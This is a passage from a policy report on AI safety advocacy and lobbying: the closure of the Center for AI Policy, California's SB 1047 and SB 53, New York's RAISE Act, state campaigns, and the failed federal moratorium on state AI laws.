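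The finding was unusually strong, but it also helped that the agency already had the power to act and that the car makers were a rich ally with their own reason to prefer cleaner fuel to new engines. Research on AI will rarely have all of these advantages.

Tests of AI systems are also harder to write into law than measurements of exhaust fumes. Casper and colleagues warn that standard tests often predict real-world effects poorly. They cite a review that found many tests of whether a model is harmless mostly measured how capable it was. If a law required models to pass such a test, a developer might comply by releasing a more capable model that was no safer.

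## What happened when an advocacy group's funding ended?

From 2023 until its money ran out in mid-2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for binding rules on catastrophic AI risk. It had ten employees and needed $1.6 million a year. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, blamed funders who preferred research to advocacy, while others thought the group's own weaknesses were more to blame.

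### A bill for a Congress that wasn't ready

Four volunteers with no political experience started CAIP in June 2023 as a 501(c)(4) organisation. Much of that team left soon after the first professionals arrived the following winter, and the group reached its full size only in January 2025. An early tax return, probably for 2023, shows revenue of $673,200 and spending of $301,500, according to Impala. Green-Lowe later said the whole venture cost about $2 million.

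The group's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024 and revised a year later to appeal more to Republicans. Under the bill, developers of the most advanced models would have to pass a private audit, and a small new federal office could block a model's release if it found the audit inadequate. The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and verify their customers' identities. Wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. Companies that contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it, and groups of victims could sue once their losses reached $1 billion.

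Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to pass this soon. He thought any binding duty on AI developers was already at the edge of what Congress would discuss, and he found that proposing a ban on superintelligence research ended meetings quickly. He planned to have a finished bill and trusted contacts ready for when a disaster or a mass movement made Congress want to act. In his view, advocates had wasted one such opening in spring 2023 because they had no concrete policy to offer.

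In the meantime, CAIP supported about a dozen smaller bills. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing one that would have spent $5 million on customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the group's closing newsletter, Kraus lists others on whistleblowers, chip security and standards for outside testing. None of the bills on that list had passed.

By May 2025 the group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power, but those bills also failed. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would have broken Washington etiquette. As a result, outsiders could not check the group's best evidence of influence.

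### The lobbying record

CAIP reported spending $483,720 on lobbying across nine filings, including $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025, according to Legis1. The total is less certain than the quarterly figure. CAIP registered as an employer of lobbyists in November 2023, so only six quarterly reports were due by the end of March 2025. The other three filings were presumably registrations or amendments, and the total counts some spending twice if an amendment repeated an earlier amount.

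The average supports this suspicion. Without the first quarter of 2025, the five earlier quarters average about $81,000 each, slightly more than CAIP spent per quarter once it had its full team. Legis1 also lists eight filings worth $531,720 for one of the lobbyists, Kate Forscey, which is more than its total for all nine of the group's filings.

CAIP probably used an outside lobbying firm in its first months, although Legis1 says that it used only its own lobbyists. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* shows a separate registration, since ended, with different lobbyists, one of them a former chief of staff to two House members. ProPublica gives no amounts.

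Whatever the exact total, CAIP spent far less on lobbying than the companies did. Meta spent $8 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 lobbying* (2025). That is about $89,000 a day across all the issues it lobbied on, which is more than CAIP spent in the whole quarter.

### From easy money to none

Fundraising was easy in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took about 80 hours and raising that person's salary took one hour, so he hired as fast as he could find good candidates.

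In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others declined to fund it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also declined, even though Impala's profile lists the institute's president, Nate Soares, as a CAIP board member.

By May CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough for five weeks. Other money might still have come, but too late. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) would not announce its grants until June, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would probably not pay until September or October. Another donor had pledged money to a sister charity that was still waiting for the IRS. Green-Lowe calculated that even if every remaining application succeeded, the money would barely cover the year.

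He saw no good way to shrink CAIP. It spent nearly all its money on staff, and two lobbyists were already covering 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. When it had tried to manage without organisers, congressional offices had asked which part of the public it represented.

Yearly grants suited this strategy badly, because a group waiting for a political opening must still exist when it comes, and CAIP had less than two years. In Baumgartner and colleagues' study of 98 issues, even well-funded campaigns for change had only about a one-in-three chance of success in that time. CAIP's failure to get a law passed is therefore weak evidence that it lobbied badly.

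### The case for paying advocates

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts from 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that at least three people were researching American AI governance for every one advocating it, and argued that the ratio should be reversed.

He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He took names from organisations' websites and LinkedIn, sorted them mostly by job title, and divided managers and support staff according to the work of the people around them. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors, and anyone who opposed active governance of AI.

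Other exclusions also affect the ratio. Counting CAIP's ten employees as advocates would lower it to about 3.1 to 1, while adding the 52 researchers he counted at GovAI and Apollo Research in Britain would raise it to about 4.6 to 1. Green-Lowe kept the list private because some organisations prefer not to be known for AI safety work, so readers can't check how he classified people. But he would have had to misclassify a great many people to reverse the result.

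Part of the argument from this ratio is that if research changes the law only by making advocates more effective, its value depends on how many advocates there are. A paper that makes each advocate 1% more effective is worth ten extra advocates if there are 1,000, but only about half an advocate if there are 56. With so few, the researcher would do more good by advocating to Congress directly.

Green-Lowe also ranked work by its distance from a decision. Advocates are one step from the officials who make the rules, and people who draft bills are two. Someone who comments on a particular proposal is three steps away, and someone who surveys the risks of AI in general is at least four. He thought most AI governance research sat at the far end of this scale. This left a long list of what he called orphaned policies, good ideas that nobody had worked out in detail or promoted to politicians.

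He said the offices he visited often lacked much more basic knowledge. In December 2024 he met with at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

This argument undervalues researchers who deal with officials directly. CSET's analysts testify and brief congressional staff, and Anderljung of GovAI helped draw up the European code without going through an advocate. Green-Lowe tried to allow for such work by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professional advocates. That still left almost three researchers for each advocate, though both assumptions were guesses.

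Estimates in dollars are even rougher. Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at CAIP, suggested that about 2.5% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, within a range of 1% to 15%. The range is wide because funders do not publish all their political grants.

Green-Lowe blamed the imbalance on who makes the grants. At the main AI safety funders, he counted about four people with research backgrounds for every political expert, and found nobody who had awarded grants at a conventional foundation. He wanted funders to publish scoring criteria, as many foundations do, so that applicants would know how many meetings or edited bills were expected from a grant.

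### The case against this group

The funders gave few details about their reasons. Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe that it respected CAIP's policy work but had "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes". It thought CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first believed, but still not good enough for a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of group it held to an especially high standard. It added that several other advocacy groups were doing great work and that there were too few donors to fund them all. Longview also said it had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could pay for.

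In a postmortem, Williams criticised CAIP more harshly than Green-Lowe had, writing that the group had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. One of them, Thomas Larsen, had concluded that political change was harder than he had expected and that CAIP was too weak to achieve its aims before superintelligence arrived.

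Williams began the postmortem believing that funders opposed advocacy in general. People familiar with the funders disagreed, and Williams came to put more weight on CAIP's own mistakes, partly because other advocacy groups did not seem to be struggling for money.

Another question was whether the Responsible AI Act was realistic. One large donor said it tried to estimate how much good a group's preferred laws would do and how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe thought CAIP should have scored well on this test, since its bill would do far more good than most. But a bill with a 1% chance of passing has to do 30 times as much good as one with a 30% chance to match it, and no one could confidently estimate how much good CAIP's bill would do or how likely it was to pass. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had proposed a common unit for such comparisons, the "micro-doom", equal to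 a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of catastrophe, but later decided that the estimates were too difficult to make.

The large funders had seen CAIP's case and declined. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argued that a small donor who steps in after they have all refused is likely to be funding a project with a hidden flaw, because large funders usually know things that small donors do not and have good reasons not to publish criticism of an applicant. Green-Lowe accepted that funders might have heard that CAIP was offending people or crowding out better groups, but said that nobody had told him so.

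Nanda's argument is sound, but it is weaker if the funders did not judge CAIP independently, and to some extent they did not. One of SFF's advisers admitted relying mainly on what people in Washington said, and other funders told Green-Lowe that third parties had advised against CAIP. A few well-connected sceptics could have caused most of the refusals. Those sceptics may have been right, but if several refusals came from the same advice, a small donor should not count each one as independent evidence.

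### What the closure cost

CAIP lost its staff first. By May, some of the team were already looking for other work, with Green-Lowe's encouragement. CAIP's lobbyists each had at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill, and they had been meeting most of the congressional staff responsible for AI about once a quarter. A successor could inherit CAIP's internal documents, which Williams collected for that purpose, but would have to rebuild those relationships.

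CAIP also left work unfinished when it stopped operating in June, while Congress was deciding whether to block state AI laws. Congressional offices had invited the group to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it had submitted fifteen. It was planning to lobby for a whistleblower bill and to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn, drawing on a network of 25 colleges.

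CAIP's lobbying reports showed none of this. It reported spending almost as much in its last working quarter as in the one before, and Legis1 took the filing as a sign of "sustained engagement".

Other groups already covered part of the agenda. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) worked on the more moderate bills, such as funding for voluntary federal standards, and Encode was lobbying on state preemption. Williams thought no remaining group would both speak openly about catastrophe and keep developing a comprehensive bill. Lobbyists have since done at least the first. The lobbying report that Jeffrey H. Starr signed in July 2026 refers openly to uncontrolled superintelligence and lists more than twice as many lobbyists as CAIP had. It also covers whistleblower protection, one of CAIP's last priorities.

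### Have funders moved towards advocacy?

ARI's history is the best reason not to conclude from CAIP's closure that funders won't support advocacy. Both groups began in 2023 and lobbied Congress, but ARI has received $16.8 million from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, enough to have run CAIP for ten years. At least one major funder was therefore willing to pay for lobbying, and chose a group with more moderate aims. It is harder to say whether any large funder would have supported CAIP's aims under better management, because no similar group was applying for funding at the time.

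Advocates have received more money since then, including Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action. But SFF told applicants in 2025 that it would limit grants for 501(c)(4) organisations, and the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, partly because of friction over policy-related grants. Research funding has grown very quickly over the same period, so advocacy's share of funding may not have risen.

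Some smaller donors changed their minds because of CAIP. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* credits Williams's postmortem and repeats its list of groups to support. Individuals can be useful because they can pay for lobbying that private foundations cannot, but they have little information to guide them. The guide's entry on FLI mentions a very large gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and little fundraising since, although most of FLI's fortune was gone by the end of 2022.

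## Who prevailed over the AI safety bills in California and New York?

While the Center for AI Policy was making no progress in Congress, other small groups helped get AI safety bills through state legislatures. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and a milder successor, SB 53, in 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Company lobbying did not stop any of these bills in the legislatures, but the governors were harder to persuade. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to rewrite most of it.

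All three bills aimed to reduce the risk of frontier models helping to cause a catastrophe. The table compares their main terms.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers above a computing threshold, with the main duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Fewer developers, closer to SB 53 |
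| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | Lower |

The California columns are based on two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) and *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The terms of the original RAISE Act come from Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

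### SB 1047, from draft to veto

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and outside groups can be its sponsors. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, a progressive non-profit.

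The sponsors supplied much of the bill's detail, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous accounts from supporters. The economic group contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that academics could use. CalCompute had little to do with preventing catastrophes, but it brought in an ally with different interests.

The bill would have required a developer to have a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down before training it. The developer would then have had to test the model and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Companies renting out enough computing power to train such a model would have had to check their customers' identities.

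Not all the amendments weakened the bill. In June 2024 the Assembly privacy committee proposed removing an exemption for some models and requiring developers to get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor from 2028. It also kept the proposed regulator, a new Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board. In August Wiener gave up the division. The amended bill instead had a nine-member board and left an existing state agency to update the computing thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The final text still included outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models.

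Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that national security risks were a federal matter. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. The firm also set up a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Wiener called this claim "categorically false". According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, every major AI company either lobbied against the bill or belonged to a trade group that did, though members do not always share their group's position.

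Some developers were more favourable. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records that Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but added "we are not certain of this". Astral Codex Ten overstates this position by counting Anthropic as a supporter.

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and so "could give the public a false sense of security". He also complained that it took no account of whether a system was used in risky settings, and that it was not based on enough evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California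 might need to act without Congress.

Astral Codex Ten dismisses the first objection, doubting that anyone really thought the bill should have covered smaller models. But the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made almost the same argument about SB 53 a year later, and said it was consistent with their position on SB 1047. The argument may have been convenient for them, since few of their members would have welcomed a bill that also covered start-ups.

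Supporters of SB 1047 suspected that Newsom was really listening to his donors. Ron Conway, a technology investor who apparently lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and had organised other technology leaders against the recall. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, also opposed the bill publicly. Personal connections like Conway's may well have mattered, but the evidence comes from the losing side and does not show what he and Newsom discussed or explain why Newsom signed SB 53.

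### What California's lobbying records show

State records are not detailed enough to calculate how much either side spent on SB 1047. Organisations that employ lobbyists in California report one total for each quarter, with no breakdown by bill (CalMatters, 2024). The lists of bills they report can also mislead. Amazon listed SB 1047 among its lobbying subjects for the last three months of 2024, according to records compiled by California Target Book, even though Newsom had vetoed the bill before that period began.

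Google's figure is the most likely to mislead. The company reported more than $10.7 million for the third quarter of 2024, the largest quarterly total by any organisation in a decade. Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) said about $10 million of Google's spending that year went towards defeating AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. Nearly all of that money concerned journalism. Google gave $9.75 million to two associations, which spent $9.7 million on a media campaign against two bills that would have made technology companies help pay for news. That left just under $1 million for everything else in the quarter. Google's report covered more than 30 bills, according to LAist, so the company probably spent far less than $1 million of its own money on SB 1047 that summer.

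The table shows reported spending to influence state policy on all subjects, in millions of dollars. A dash means the published analyses give no amount.

| Organisation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | – | at least 4.6 |
| Google | at least 10.7 | over 3.5 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | 0.3 |
| Anthropic | none reported | over 0.2 |
| OpenAI | nearly 0.14 | over 0.155 |
| TechEquity | – | nearly 0.2 |

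TechEquity is a non-profit that supports AI regulation, and its action fund backed SB 53. The five companies together spent about 44 times as much as TechEquity in 2025. But TechEquity was one of dozens of groups supporting the bill, and Anthropic, one of the five companies, also supported it. The records for the sponsors of the two bills are less detailed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's tax return does not divide its 2024 lobbying fees between Sacramento and Washington.

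OpenAI spent less on lobbying in California in 2024 than TechEquity did in 2025, but still got the veto it wanted. Meta, which campaigns against AI regulation across the country, spent more on lobbying the state in 2025 than in any year since it began in 2010, yet SB 53 became law.

Companies can also give money to charities at a Californian official's request, which the state calls a behested payment. Meta made 34 of these in 2025, worth $1.245 million, some at Newsom's request. His spokesman said such gifts do not influence the governor's decisions. Google gave $10,000 at Wiener's request while Wiener was working on SB 53, and he did not drop the bill.

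### Why SB 53 became law

In February 2025, Wiener introduced a bill that was largely about protecting whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Whistleblower protections were the part of SB 1047 that companies had resisted least. Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about them in long letters to legislators in 2024, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). The new bill disappointed some supporters of SB 1047.

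Newsom had meanwhile asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had campaigned against SB 1047, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener then added disclosure and incident-reporting requirements to his bill.

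The state Senate voted 37–0 on 28 May, before the report came out, so its vote is weak evidence of support for the safety rules that became law. The Assembly's 45–7 vote on 12 September, recorded in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), is better evidence. SB 53 won slightly fewer votes there than SB 1047 had, but less than half as many members voted against it.

Since the legislature passed both bills, a good explanation has to account for Newsom's decision.

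SB 53 may have become law where SB 1047 failed because its duties are weaker. It mainly requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow their own published plans, and report serious incidents. It does not require specific tests or block a model's release. The maximum penalty is $1 million. SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. That cap would have been at least $10 million, because the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train.

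SB 53 also became milder between July and September 2025. To meet opponents' concerns, Wiener removed independent audits planned for 2030, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, and dropped whistleblower protections for contractors. The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers, and a state department may now only recommend updates to the legislature. The bill also blocked cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject. Even so, the main trade associations were not satisfied. The Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted more amendments, including 60 days for companies to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

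One of Newsom's objections in his veto message was that SB 1047 lacked a basis in evidence. He could hardly say the same of SB 53, which drew on the expert report he had commissioned. Wiener did not follow all of the report's advice, however. The experts had emphasised independent evaluation, which the final bill no longer required. They had also advised against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models, but SB 53 uses one. It therefore concentrates on large companies even more than SB 1047 did, so Newsom's complaint about ignoring smaller models was evidently not decisive.

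Anthropic's support was also firmer in 2025. It argued that the bill would legally require practices it already followed, so competitors could not gain an advantage by abandoning them. The letter describes the September version of the bill, which suggests the letter arrived late. By then the bill had passed the Assembly privacy committee 10–0. An endorsement from a frontier developer may have made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill, but Musk's endorsement had not saved SB 1047. OpenAI urged Newsom to let companies follow only federal standards, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some Californian AI bills might unconstitutionally restrict trade between states.

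Public opinion cannot explain the difference, because it was already favourable before the veto. In a widely quoted poll from the Center for AI Safety, the sister charity of one of SB 1047's sponsors, 77% of Californians supported the idea of required safety tests. Support was still 62%, with 25% against, in a fairer poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

The list of SB 53's supporters is also a poor measure of the bill's popularity. It has 56 entries, compared with nine opposed or seeking amendments, but it counts Encode three times under slightly different names and includes the Center for AI Policy, which had stopped operating three months before the hearing.

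The sponsors' experience probably helped them decide what to give up. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor of SB 53. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Action Fund, later ran state affairs at Encode. Pluribus News reported that Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, called 2024 "a huge learning year". After the veto of SB 1047, the policy writer Dean Ball suggested breaking it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules. SB 53 included the last two.

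Two bills are too few to separate the effects of these causes. The weaker duties and the expert report are the most convincing explanations because both were new by the time of the second bill and directly related to Newsom's objections. The sponsors showed their skill mainly by accepting a weaker bill, so it is hard to count that skill as a separate cause.

### How the RAISE Act changed after it passed

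Alex Bores, a state assembly member who once worked at the software company Palantir, and Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, wrote the RAISE Act. Bores told Transformer that he had sent leading AI companies two drafts before introducing it. Some replied with detailed comments. According to Bores, certain Californian venture capital groups declined to suggest changes and later spent heavily trying to defeat it. Labour groups, some investors and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. Advocacy groups' part in the drafting is less clear than in California, where sponsors are named on the bill.

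The most visible opponent was the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz. In a memo to legislators quoted in Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), the network accepted regulation of "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but called the New York bills too broad. According to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025), it wanted Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, and Y Combinator backed the campaign. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, also asked for a veto.

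New York's disclosure records include lobbying contracts, so this campaign is easier to follow than the one in California. Transformer found that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 for 2025. One firm's plan included petitions, social media and recruiting local people to "champion responsible AI". The network also spent more than $100,000 on online advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills. Almost $60,000 of that bought Google advertisements about the RAISE Act, which appeared more than six million times. The contracts covered other bills too, so the network probably spent less than the two totals combined on opposing the RAISE Act.

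Larger companies lobbied as well. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Anthropic registered to lobby there for the first time in July 2025. The published accounts give no total for the RAISE Act's supporters, so the two sides' spending there cannot be compared. Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since two years earlier, when technology companies fought his bill on children's use of social media, which became law.

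The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, but New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes. The governor agrees to sign it, and legislators promise to pass the changes in the next session. Hochul often uses this process (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). In December she sent back a draft that replaced the entire bill with text copied almost verbatim from California's SB 53 (City & State, 2025). Bores and Gounardes had wanted a stronger law, and the talks were deadlocked at first.

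Legislative leaders then won some concessions, and Hochul signed the act on 19 December. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, compared with 15 days in California. The state will also create an office to receive the reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But the bill lost its most demanding rule, which barred a company from releasing a model if its own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

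Gounardes introduced the agreed changes in January 2026. They narrow the act to fewer developers, reduce the penalties and postpone enforcement until 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The original threshold was based on training costs, so it could have covered a company with expensive models and no revenue. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is thought to be one. California's main duties would not apply to such a company because they depend on revenue.

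It is not publicly known which companies, if any, asked Hochul for the Californian text. Bores blamed pressure from the technology industry, Fox News reported in *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. The American Prospect, which broke the story, wrote that the industry preferred the new language and that technology interests had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Her spokeswoman would not discuss the details. Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry association, warned in June that the bill would squander New York's position in AI, and in December it thanked Hochul for aligning the law with California's.

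The fundraisers make the industry's influence plausible, but Hochul also had ordinary reasons to copy SB 53. Companies would face similar rules in both states, and the law would be easier to defend while President Trump was preparing an order against state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had wanted a veto but got a weaker law, which was closer to what Tech:NYC wanted.

SB 53's sponsors had also unintentionally made the rewrite easier, because a concession they had accepted to satisfy Newsom gave Hochul a finished text that another Democratic governor had already signed. One person involved told Transformer that a law meant as a floor for AI regulation had "suddenly become the ceiling". By this time Bores was also running for Congress, and Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million, was advertising against him.

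### Campaigns in Republican-led states

In 2026 Encode and the Secure AI Project promoted bills similar to SB 53 in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. They spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March, excluding staff time, according to the Washington Examiner. That is a lot for one small state, but only about a fifth of the value of the American Innovators Network's contracts in New York.

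The Nebraska bill, introduced by Senator Tanya Storer, would have required AI companies with revenue of at least $500 million to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. They would also have had to report incidents to the state attorney general, who could have updated the law's main definitions, according to Recording Law's *Nebraska AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). California had dropped a similar power from SB 53. The Nebraska bill died on 17 April, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

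That same week Governor Jim Pillen signed a different AI bill, which sets rules for chatbots, including protections for children, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). As introduced, it would have made companies tell children that a chatbot is not a person and prevent it from forming romantic or sexual relationships with them. Tech Nebraska, the local industry group, considered this a common-sense approach, according to Silicon Prairie News' *Business Innovation Act funding, AI regulation and online design code* (2026). The Examiner connects the two non-profits' lobbying to Storer's bill, not to the chatbot law, so there is no good reason to credit them with its passage.

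In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, days before he introduced a safety bill that both groups supported. Encode then commissioned a poll and texted voters about the results. The timing of the donation looks bad but does not show that it bought the bill, because both groups had registered lobbyists in Utah months earlier and Fiefia may already have been planning it. In Tennessee, the two groups ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety from Washington and San Francisco. The bill there was still before the legislature in late April.

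The Examiner presents all this as a coordinated left-wing effort to divide Republican states from the Trump administration, which opposed such laws. It notes that Encode has received money from foundations linked to Pierre Omidyar, the billionaire founder of eBay, and that the head of the Secure AI Project spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. Encode replied that it is nonpartisan and works with both parties, and the Secure AI Project said that legislators often approach it first. The article also quotes a 2021 warning about conservative organisations that accept liberal money, but the warning was not about these bills.

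The criticism is partly fair. A campaign named after Tennesseans should say clearly who runs it, and voters have an interest in knowing that similar bills in several states had the same backers. But opponents of regulation do the same thing. The American Innovators Network, backed by Californian venture capital, paid a firm for what the contract called "hyperlocal activation services" in New York. Outside support is also a poor test of whether a bill would work, and local legislators still had to introduce these bills and vote on them.

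Encode had more success in Illinois, which Democrats control. It lists SB 315, an AI safety law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in 2026, among its recent wins, though that does not show how much Encode contributed. If Encode is right that SB 315 is the strongest such law in the country, Hochul's decision did not make SB 53 the limit for every state.

### What money can and cannot explain

Lobbying budgets are poor predictors of these results. The companies had far more money in both 2024 and 2025, but they could not stop California's legislature from passing a safety bill in either year. The bill and the governor's willingness to sign it changed between those years. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the administration's position mattered more than either side's resources.

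Money may still help explain why the laws are so limited. Companies could afford lawyers and lobbyists to review each draft of SB 53 and request changes, and most of the late changes favored them. Small groups could get a bill introduced and passed, but they had less to offer a governor who was willing to let it fail. Some of the companies' influence at that stage may also have come from relationships that cost almost nothing in the year of the bill, such as Conway's help during the recall.

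SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act also drew far more attention than most bills, and judging the industry's influence only by them would leave out some of its clearest victories. *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* (Wu, 2025) reports that technology companies spent at least $2.5 million lobbying Sacramento in the first half of 2025, and that one of their biggest successes was blocking bills on data centres' energy use. In 2024 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly privacy committee, withdrew her own bill against AI discrimination after the Senate drastically reduced it.

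TechEquity founder Catherine Bracy told CalMatters that a company's political fund can frighten legislators even if the company never spends the money on their races. If she is right, some safety bills may never reach a vote.

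## Who prevailed in Congress?

By early December 2026, Congress had neither overridden state AI laws nor passed a frontier AI safety law. Technology companies had tried and failed twice in 2025 to get a federal ban on state AI regulation, even with help from the White House. Nvidia did better that year, when Congress dropped a bill that would have restricted its chip sales to China. A year later, congressional leaders agreed to put three tougher chip bills into the annual defence bill.

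### The ten-year moratorium

The idea of stopping states from regulating AI came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, who proposed it in 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). The following year, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Technology companies and venture capitalists argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China catch up. The measure was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

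The moratorium initially had the support of Republican leaders in both chambers and of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. Because it was part of a bill that Republicans were determined to pass, its opponents had to get it removed rather than wait for it to stall.

The tax bill was going through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, such a bill may contain only provisions that affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband. Advocacy groups warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the entire $42 billion broadband programme, not just the $500 million set aside for AI, Axios (2025) reported. This drew more scrutiny from the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule.

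Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most vocal Republican opponent, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy. But critics said even the exempted laws could be blocked if they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, PBS reported. Advocacy groups argued that Tennessee would lose its protections for children and artists. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing to remove the moratorium.

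The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove his own measure once it had clearly lost. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it. Blackburn did not reject preemption in principle. According to the Carnegie Endowment, she said Congress should first pass its own laws on children's safety and online privacy.

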